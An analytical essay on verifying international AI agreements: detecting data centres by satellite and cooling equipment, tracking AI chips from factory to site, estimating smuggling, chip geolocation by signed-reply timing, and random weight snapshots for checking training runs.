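None of these signs shows what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish an AI data centre from one that stores files or hosts websites, and they expect that monitors will sometimes confuse data centres with other industrial buildings. Monitors who found an undeclared site would still have to go inside to check what its chips are used for.

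### From 100,000 chips to 100

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small an AI data centre can be before monitors can no longer find it. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. The table gives their assessment for four sizes, measured in H100-equivalents.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | If nobody hides the site | If the owner hides it |
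|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but monitors cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Monitors cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hotel or hospital | Hard to tell from other buildings | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign from outside | No distinctive sign from outside |

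A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has so much cooling for its size. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. Tall cooling towers on the ground are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts and usually serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

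Data centres with 1,000 H100-equivalents use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad that supermarkets and offices also have. Central chillers of some kind serve 3% of American commercial buildings but 19% of the floor space, so they are more common on larger buildings. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

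Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side as well as from above. But these pictures show only the outside of a building, and a country can refuse overflights. Monitoring internet traffic does not help much either, because the heavy data exchange during training is between chips inside the site.

How much these gaps matter depends on the compute limit an agreement sets. At 40% of their top speed, 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, which gives monitors plenty of time. The same chips would complete 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. The absolute limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Monitors might therefore be able to enforce the highest limit without finding a site of 1,000 chips, but not the lowest.

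The detection limit is also effectively a limit in megawatts, and chips are becoming more efficient. If a new chip does twice as much computing per watt, a 10-megawatt site holds twice as many H100-equivalents but looks much the same from space. An agreement with a fixed limit on computing would therefore slowly become harder to enforce.

The table's last column is the least certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their analysis of deliberate hiding is thin, and that nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows what those agencies could find by combining all their methods. Records of chip production and ownership leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, which sets an upper limit on the size of a hidden site, but that limit is ten times the largest size in the table.

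### Four misses below 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10-megawatt figure from a single source. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that uses satellite images to classify whether a site is a data centre. He tested it on sites labelled with their power capacity. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The smallest was labelled as a small university cluster.

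The four misses were the only sites below 10 megawatts in the sample. A program that recognised 53% of such sites would still have about a 5% chance of missing all four, so the results are compatible with a moderate success rate. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so we cannot tell from the data whether Clymer's program starts to fail at 9 megawatts or at 4.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites they tested, so the perfect score for those sites is hard to interpret. If there were 20, a program with a true success rate of 86% would still have a 5% chance of recognising them all. They also do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. Since somebody had already identified and labelled every site in the sample, the test provides little evidence of how well the program would recognise a site whose owner is trying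 to keep it secret.

The result is consistent with the physical argument, because cooling towers become uneconomic at about the size where the program began to miss sites. That makes 10 megawatts a sensible rough detection threshold for sites that nobody is hiding. More effort or secret methods might still find some smaller sites, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge.

### Epoch AI's map

Finding a picture that shows a data centre is harder than recognising the data centre in it. Epoch has worked publicly on finding such pictures since November 2025, when it launched its map in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

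Its researchers usually read news reports, company announcements and social media posts before turning to satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the area for freshly cleared land. They recognised Amazon's buildings there because the buildings resembled an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

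Permits supply details that images do not. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air quality permit, and local governments often publish the applications online. An application may list the number and capacity of the generators, the planned buildings, the address and the owner. Backup capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but many of the largest AI data centres now have much less of it than they would need to run at full power.

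Epoch AI now lists 96 sites, whose computing equipment has a combined power capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. The average is about 157 megawatts, well above the size at which Clymer's program began to fail. The largest, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of 1,037 megawatts. Epoch warns that many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing and could add up to a significant amount of computing. The practical lower limit of a public search like this is therefore roughly ten times the size of the smallest site that a satellite image can reveal.

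### Estimating power from fans

To estimate how much computing a site can do, Epoch counts its cooling units. Its researchers studied the specifications of hundreds of products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Then

computing power in watts = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. If a building has 40 chillers that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, and the overhead is 1.2, its computers use up to 40 × 1.5 / 1.2 = 50 megawatts. Epoch estimates the whole building's peak power consumption by multiplying this by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and usually by 1.4 for others.

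At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts, so the estimate was off by less than 1%.

Few estimates can be checked this well. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch could compare its estimates with another figure, such as a chip count, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch had used some of the same data to adjust its model, so errors at new sites are probably larger. Epoch's further analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

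Estimating a data centre's power from its cooling equipment can produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, although such a building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Other evidence helps in these cases. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch compared six sources, whose estimates of each building's power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

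An uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 hardly matters for judging whether a site is large, but it matters a lot for checking a declaration. If Epoch estimates a site at 500 megawatts, the true figure could easily be from about 360 to 700. An unreported hall using 50 megawatts, enough for some 50,000 H100s, would fall within that uncertainty, just as 8 kg of plutonium falls within the uncertainty in the annual accounts of a large reprocessing plant.

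Inspectors would have to look for an undeclared hall from inside the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors check that a nuclear plant matches the design its owner submitted. Inspectors at a data centre could check the finished building for rooms missing from its plans.

### What the 15% figure means

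Published accounts disagree about how much of the world's AI computing Epoch's map leaves out. TechSpot reported that a "hidden subset" of obscure facilities made up roughly 15% of the AI computing that chip makers had delivered by November 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten interpreted the same 15% as the share Epoch had found. The public already knew where most AI chips were if TechSpot is right, but knew about only a small minority if Koopmanschap and Barten are.

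Koopmanschap and Barten are right that 15% was the share of AI compute that Epoch's map covered. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's original wording, "this subset is an estimated 15% of AI compute", in a passage about what the map contains. Epoch's current methodology confirms this, putting the map's coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026. If 15% had been the hidden share, coverage would have fallen from 85% to 46% during a year in which Epoch kept adding sites.

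The other 54% isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on the United States and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, including many whose locations are well known. Still, a small team using public sources appears to have located between 30% and 79% of the world's AI computing (90% confidence interval), at a time when most owners were not trying to hide it.

### Ten thousand false leads

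Suppose a government wants to search a country with a million sizeable buildings, ten of which are undeclared AI data centres. It has a program that flags all ten, along with 1% of the other buildings. The program will produce about 10,000 false leads, so only about one in 1,000 flagged buildings will be an undeclared AI data centre.

Analysts could look at 10,000 images again in 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one person, if each image took half an hour. Inspectors could not feasibly visit all the buildings, because at 18 inspections a year, the most that New START allowed each side, they would need more than 500 years.

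The problem is worse for smaller sites. If the country's buildings were like American ones, a government search for the kind of air conditioner that cools 100 H100-equivalents would flag about 43% of them.

Checking flagged buildings against other records can shorten the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search flags ten undeclared AI data centres and 10,000 other buildings. Electricity records show a constant load of 10 megawatts at only 2% of the other buildings, which leaves 200. Permits and company registers then identify 95% of these as factories, hospitals or declared data centres, which leaves ten. If each check also wrongly rules out a tenth of the undeclared centres, about eight of them remain. Inspectors would have about 18 places to visit, and almost half would be undeclared centres.

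In practice, electricity records would probably remove fewer false leads than that. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, but a building with a large cooling plant is likely to use a lot of electricity whatever it is for. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines all run around the clock. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

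There are also many ordinary data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range is probably too low. Monitors could remove the declared ones from their list, but only if the agreement also required states to declare data centres that do no AI work.

Electricity records do not cover sites that generate their own power. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* forecasts that on-site plants at data centres will reach a combined 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and that another 10 gigawatts could follow in 2027 if every project with a signed tenant is finished on time. But these plants can be seen and heard. Cleanview identified six nearly finished projects from satellite images, and neighbours of another project compare the sound of its turbines to jet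 engines.

The government being monitored controls most of these records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a foreign government could obtain grid data through espionage, or look for unexplained jumps in imports of chips and other components. Baker and colleagues would also ask the suppliers of specialised data centre equipment for their sales records. UNSCOM used a similar method when it traced Iraq's imports of growth medium, but this would be harder in a country that made its own cooling equipment.

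A tip from an insider avoids much of this sorting because it gives analysts a single building to study closely. A 1% false alarm rate does much less harm when there is only one building to check. But after the false story about Iraq's mobile biological laboratories, no careful government would rely on a tip it could not check against other evidence.

### Listening and looking for a data centre under water

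*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) compares heat, sound, optical and radar sensing as ways to detect a hypothetical data centre on the seabed, where a state trains a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed containers. Such a site would use 150 to 200 megawatts, including its supporting equipment.

Nobody has built anything close to that. Microsoft kept a container with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. It used 240 kilowatts and had no AI chips. The Chinese company Highlander runs small commercial sites off Hainan and Shanghai. The Shanghai site, which is only partly submerged, was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

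Infrared satellites would probably miss the imagined site in most coastal waters. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming by dividing the site's heat by the heat needed to warm the water flowing past it by 1°C. In very calm water, a 150-megawatt site would warm the water by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when only the top ten metres mix. An infrared satellite might detect this warming, because it exceeds the natural variation in sea surface temperature, which is about 0.3 to 0.5°C in the more stable regions. In open coastal water, the warming would usually be smaller than the natural variation. SatVu's sharper images would not help much, because its camera uses a band poorly suited to measuring sea temperature, and satellites that measure it well have much coarser resolution.

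This result is less hopeful than the 2024 assessment by Wasil and colleagues, who called infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. They were writing about computing facilities in general, and a hot roof on land is much easier to see than a warm patch of sea.

Microphones in the water would do slightly better. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. In shallow water, sound weakens by roughly

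loss in decibels = 15 × log₁₀ *r*

where *r* is the distance in metres. Teague and colleagues put the hum at 127 to 147 decibels one metre from the source and the quietest sound a sensor could pick out at about 75. The sound can therefore lose between 52 and 72 decibels and still be detectable, which gives a range of about 3 to 60 kilometres. They think 5 to 20 kilometres is more realistic, because shallow water absorbs more sound over long distances than the formula allows for.

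A country's territorial sea extends 22 kilometres from its coast, so foreign monitors would usually have to place their sensors inside it. The sensors would also pick up ships, wind farms and pumping stations, which hum at the same frequencies. To find out what was making the noise, monitors could send an underwater drone to map the seabed with sonar, but the host country could detect the sonar. Teague and colleagues conclude that the agreement would have to permit these surveys.

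Optical satellites cannot see containers 30 metres underwater, and radar satellites get almost no echo from them. Both are much more useful while a state is building the site. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that a site of this size needs. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar can spot them at night and through cloud, so analysts can compare the two records to find a ship that has stopped broadcasting. The containers would also have to come from a shipyard able to build large pressure vessels, and Teague and colleagues assume there are 20 to 30 such shipyards.

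The American search for the Krasnoyarsk radar took years because analysts had to cover the whole eastern Soviet Union. Here, analysts could start with a few dozen ships and shipyards. Early warning would be valuable because a site of this size could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP within a month of being switched on.

Repairs would provide another chance to detect a data centre on the seabed. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have a fault about every half hour. Technicians on land fix many faults by hand, for instance by cleaning or reseating a connector. They could not do that inside a sealed underwater container, so the owner would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep sending ships, which satellites could see.

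There would be less to see if the state had finished laying its cables before monitoring began. But Teague and colleagues consider a secret underwater site much less likely than one underground or inside an ordinary industrial building. The best time to detect an underground site is also during construction, and Scher and Thiergart mention existing methods of detecting such work. Koopmanschap and Barten add that seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up vibrations from buried machinery, but only from close by, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

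### Sites below the registration limit

A developer could also spread a training run over many sites that are each too small to require registration, according to simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman works, have proposed that owners register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. That threshold is far below what a satellite could detect, so enforcing it would depend on honest declarations and information from people.

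Rahman recommends that the limit cover memory as well as speed. Chips have to hold the model in memory during training, so memory limits the size of the model a site can train. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, and a limit based only on speed would understate what a site full of them can do. Under Rahman's rule, owners would have to register any site that exceeded either the speed or the memory of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. An ordinary server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes and would stay exempt, as would most research workstations.

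Rahman estimates that the memory rule would make a secret training run of 10^25 FLOP about 50% more expensive. It would also force the developer to use about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality. A wealthy government might accept the cost, but more sites need more deliveries, buildings and workers, each of which could reveal the project. Rahman therefore rates the rule as only moderately effective by itself. His figures come from a model that he extrapolated well beyond published experiments, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

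Whistleblower programmes would be more likely to expose projects that employ more people. If each person who knows about a project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 20 people has an 18% chance of exposure and one with 200 people has an 87% chance. The American programme for securities fraud pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016 after three people reported its misuse of customer funds, and they later received $83 million (Wasil et al.). The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips, and Rahman proposes extending these rewards to reports of unauthorised training runs.

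The 1% in this example is invented, and the assumption of independence would be weakest for a secret state project, where reports would matter most. The state could watch all the workers and threaten their families, which would lower everyone's chance of reporting at once. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to work well against companies but poorly against governments. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees do not have to find their own way to contact the monitors. These would help at declared companies and laboratories, whose staff might know about a secret site elsewhere.

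Rahman also recommends challenge inspections of suspected sites. The equipment, records or staff at one site could lead inspectors to the rest of a network. He advises inspecting several suspected sites at once. He also warns that inspectors who reach a site may still be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger project.

The New START inspections have been cited as a precedent, but they covered only declared sites. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which can cover undeclared sites, are a closer match, but no government is publicly known to have requested one. A request could expose the source behind it, and for a small AI site that source would probably be a person, because satellites could detect little.

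## Counting AI chips from factory to data centre

A data centre with 100 H100s looks like many other buildings from outside, but its chips come through one of the narrowest supply chains in industry. If monitors tracked each chip from the factory to where its owner installs it, they would not have to recognise the building.

### Few factories, many chips

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the logic with data. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into a single unit. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration would let monitors track every new AI chip through production, testing and packaging until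 its owner installs it at a monitored site. The parties would halt production at any factory that monitors could not track.

Monitors could also compare what goes into a production stage with what comes out. Suppose each AI chip needs eight stacks of memory, the memory makers report shipping 8.4 million stacks to the packaging plant, and the plant reports one million finished chips. Those chips contain 8 million stacks, so the plant would have to explain the other 400,000, enough for 50,000 more chips. The extra stacks might be in storage or spoiled, so monitors would need to see the stock and the scrap. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for plutonium, but chips are easier to track because people can count them one by one.

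A secret chip factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips is infeasible, because the plant would be too large and complex. If weaker chips became good enough for a forbidden training run, simpler factories would matter too, but they expect even those to be easier to find than the data centres that used their chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres because secret data centres may be hard to detect, and a developer can spread one training run over many of them. Chips are also closer to the activity that an agreement would limit, and few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centres, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

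The main weakness of their approach is that companies had already bought millions of AI chips before any such system existed, and monitors would have to find those first. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments declare their chips and that inspectors then visit, count them and install cameras. This resembles the baseline inspections of the INF Treaty, but chips are much smaller than missiles. A stock of 100,000 H100s fits in 12,500 standard eight-chip servers, which an owner can move by truck.

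If monitors tracked all new chips, the hidden stock would stop growing while the declared stock multiplied, and the owner of the hidden chips would gradually fall behind the leading developers. But AI chips last for several years, so the hidden ones could still complete a training run of a fixed size.

### Twenty million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used its figures for the end of 2025 to work out how many chips nobody had traced. They subtracted the 15.7 million chips with a known owner from the total of 20.2 million, which left 4.5 million. Of these, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

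The 15.7 million appear to belong to seven American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have a 71% share, or about 14.3 million. Its methodology includes separate estimates for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and Elon Musk's xAI.

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
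| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| All others | 3.36 |

The units that Koopmanschap and Barten call chips are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the same total, about 20 million, in that unit. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s in peak 8-bit arithmetic speed. A million H100-equivalents could therefore be a million H100s or about 435,000 TPUv7s, so an inspector who counts chips also has to record their type.

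The total is also out of date. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *AI chips*, Epoch AI's list of its latest releases. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock tripled in 2025, as Epoch estimates, companies bought about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. At 2.5 times that rate, they would buy about 33 million in 2026, and the world's stock would pass 50 million by the end of the year.

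### The largest possible hidden cluster

A hidden cluster can contain at most the chips that manufacturers have made and monitors have not located. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of roughly a million chips assumes that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million.

That assumption is a judgement, since nobody has published a full list of the smaller owners. Some are easy to identify, such as Tesla, which disclosed that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025. Epoch thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia chips it has not assigned to an owner.

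A million H100s running at 40% of their top speed could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three days and one of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. The bound therefore rules out very few training runs by itself, but it is more useful when combined with satellite images. A single site holding all the chips would need about 1,000 megawatts, almost as much as the largest site on Epoch's map. To keep every site below 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites begin to miss them, the owner would have to split the chips among about 100 sites.

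The bound also assumes that chips with a known owner are not in the hidden cluster. Ownership records alone cannot establish this. American companies often build data centres abroad, and Epoch's ownership data do not cover where the chips are or who uses them. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic, and the chips stayed under xAI's name. Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries, which US export rules generally allowed as of early 2026.

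One million H100-equivalents is too low a starting estimate for a government worried about a secret Chinese project. Epoch attributes 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group, but doesn't say which companies have them or where. Adding its median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.8 million. A Chinese government worried about a secret US project would start from more than 15 million. Each government could lower its estimate only as inspectors counted chips at declared sites.

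Customs records can at least show which country the chips went to. In October 2026 Epoch used them to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. An agreement between the two countries could therefore cover about 82% of this computing power on their own territory. For the other 18%, they would need help from the host countries or the companies that own the chips.

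Many chips are also between the factory and the data centre at any time. Epoch estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other 4 to 8 million were with server assemblers, on their way to customers or waiting for installation. That could be more than the 4.5 million without a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that chips are easier to divert in transit if the violator needs only a few.

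### Errors in the count

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts Nvidia chips from 2022, Google chips from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips from 2024. Earlier chips are missing, but they probably make up a small part of the total because sales have grown so fast. The count also leaves out other manufacturers, such as Meta, which has installed hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design.

Epoch does not subtract retired chips, so it slightly overstates the working stock. Retired chips could cause more trouble under an agreement, because an owner could report chips as scrapped and move them to a secret site. If owners scrapped 5% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents in a year, that would be about a million, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for. Inspectors would need to watch the chips being destroyed, as OPCW inspectors do with chemical weapons.

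The estimates can change a lot. In March 2026 Epoch cut its figure for one Amazon chip, the Trainium2, from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after finding better data, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales. A month later it found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip owners puts the error at about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total. The correction changed that category by as much as the supposed limit on a hidden cluster.

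Official inspectors should be able to count AI chips more accurately than Epoch, which infers most of its numbers from company revenue, average prices and analysts' reports. Epoch's 90% ranges for individual chips and quarters mostly span a factor of about two. Inspectors with access to production records could count actual chips. Their largest remaining errors would probably come from old stock, theft and false reports of scrapping.

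Chips made in China are harder to count from outside. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes Ascend AI chips for Huawei, and some have come from TSMC, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of AI computing power in China. The estimate of Huawei's output is based on analysts and press reports, and Epoch assumes that the company sold all of it. An agreement that tracked chips only at TSMC would miss those made by SMIC, so China would have to admit inspectors to its factories.

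### What smugglers have shown

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have evaded these controls in ways that a violator of an AI agreement could copy.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia found servers holding the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips missing, though nobody has proved that they went to China.

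Spot checks would quickly expose a gap of this size. If inspectors picked ten chips at random from the import records and asked to see each one, they would have a 99% chance of picking at least one that was missing. They would have to pick from the records because the missing chips would not be on the shelves.

Even an accurate list of chips does not help if inspectors can be shown the wrong chip. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee quotes a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site. It reported that when smugglers learned of a coming inspection, they copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China and attached them to other servers. Inspectors therefore need an identifier that nobody can copy onto another machine. Random visits at short notice would also leave smugglers less time to prepare.

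The largest criminal case involves the American server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors accused several employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company. Prosecutors explicitly claim in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest they think at least half of the total did. American officials had put a hold on shipments to the front company earlier, but prosecutors did not bring charges until 2026. The case shows that investigators can take longer to establish a diversion than a large cluster takes to complete a training run.

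Epoch counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations of chip smuggling to China through the end of 2025. If investigators and journalists had found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be about 1.2 million, and if they had found 80%, about 375,000. Epoch's median estimate is 530,000, which also discounts the allegations because some may be false and some chips may never have reached China.

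The detection rate matters most here and is the least certain number. Epoch uses a median of 25%, partly because researchers have found similar rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is as easy to detect.

Epoch therefore made a separate estimate from sales inside China, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. After adding chips that buyers brought in without a dealer, it reached a median estimate of 700,000 chips for the two years. Combining both methods gives an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

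CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That is close to Epoch's estimate of 169,000 for the same year. But Epoch took many of its assumptions about sellers and sales from the CNAS study, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

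The smuggled chips probably do not form one large cluster, since many of the sellers journalists interviewed dealt in dozens or hundreds at a time. A government could collect them, but it would have to deal with many owners and deliveries. Under an agreement, the more immediate problem would be getting companies to declare them. Selling these chips is legal inside China, but a company that declared them might expose its supplier or lose its next shipment.

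### Timing a chip's reply

A chip could prove its identity and rough location if it contained a private key, a secret number used to sign messages. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server checks the signature against a matching public key. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is unpredictable.

No signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives after *t* seconds, the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

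*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Dividing by two allows for the trip there and back, so each millisecond corresponds to at most 150 kilometres.

Suppose a company has declared that its chips are in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply in 10 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China. A reply from Guangzhou, about 2,550 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

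A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because the chip may be nearby on a busy network. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables rarely follow a straight line. Even with a straight cable and no other delay, a chip 1,000 kilometres away would take 10 milliseconds to reply, and the server could only place it within 1,500 kilometres. Monitors can narrow the area by timing replies to several servers and finding where the circles around them overlap. With servers nearby, this could show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but probably not which side of the narrow strait between Malaysia and Singapore it is on.

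The chip also needs time to compute its signature. If monitors subtract five milliseconds for this and someone finds a way to compute the signature in one, the chip could be up to 600 kilometres farther away than it seems. Monitors can avoid this error by subtracting nothing, but then they need servers closer to the chips.

The check locates the key, so it locates the chip only if the two are together. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would respond on time while the chip was used in China. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue and think that chips would probably need better protection against tampering. They also suggest adding a separate processor next to existing chips. Monitors would then have to make sure that nobody detached the processor and moved the chip without it.

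Chips that stop responding create false alarms. If 1% of a million chips did not respond on a given day because of faults, repairs or power cuts, monitors would have 10,000 chips to account for. A violator could hide a diversion by taking a few chips at a time and reporting each as broken, so inspectors would still have to visit sites and examine the chips reported as broken.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which as drafted would require location checks on AI chips subject to export controls. In July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Epoch reports that China later restricted imports of the H20.

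China's objection would be hard to dismiss in negotiations, even if the H20 has no hidden functions. An American company would design the chip and probably install its key, and Chinese engineers would struggle to prove that the same circuits could not also send other data or switch the chip off. The United States would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip that reported its location. Inspectors with cameras and a list of chips could do without either company's keys, but they would have to enter the data centres, whereas a timed reply reveals only roughly where a chip is.

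## Checking what declared AI data centres compute

A company can let inspectors count every chip in its data centre and still use those chips for a forbidden training run. Checking a chip's location does not show what it is calculating. Reading its memory could expose the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies all the weights has the model. Inspectors therefore need evidence of the chips' calculations that does not reveal the weights.

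### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to get such evidence. A chip's firmware, its basic built-in software, would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the weights in its memory. The owner would store the copy, and the chip would keep only a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the copy. Nobody can work back from the hash to the weights, but if the owner later produced different weights, their hash would not match. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

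The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, with the training data in the order it was used, the settings, and the full weights at regular intervals. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the owner would have to say which run it came from. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of that run, repeat the computation from one saved point to the next, and check that they arrived at nearly the same weights. They would do this on a small cluster of chips that both sides trusted, cut off from outside networks, so that the only information to leave the building was whether the check had passed. A confirmed transcript would show how much computation the run had used.

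Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of chips. If 1% of an owner's chips took part in a secret run, 299 checks would give a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. But a chip is only useful as evidence if it recorded a snapshot during the run. Shavit assumed that each chip records one every ten days on average. At that rate, 95% of the participating chips would record at least one snapshot in a 30-day run, and inspectors would need 314 checks for a 95% chance of picking one that did. In a one-week run, only about half would record one, and inspectors would need 594 checks.

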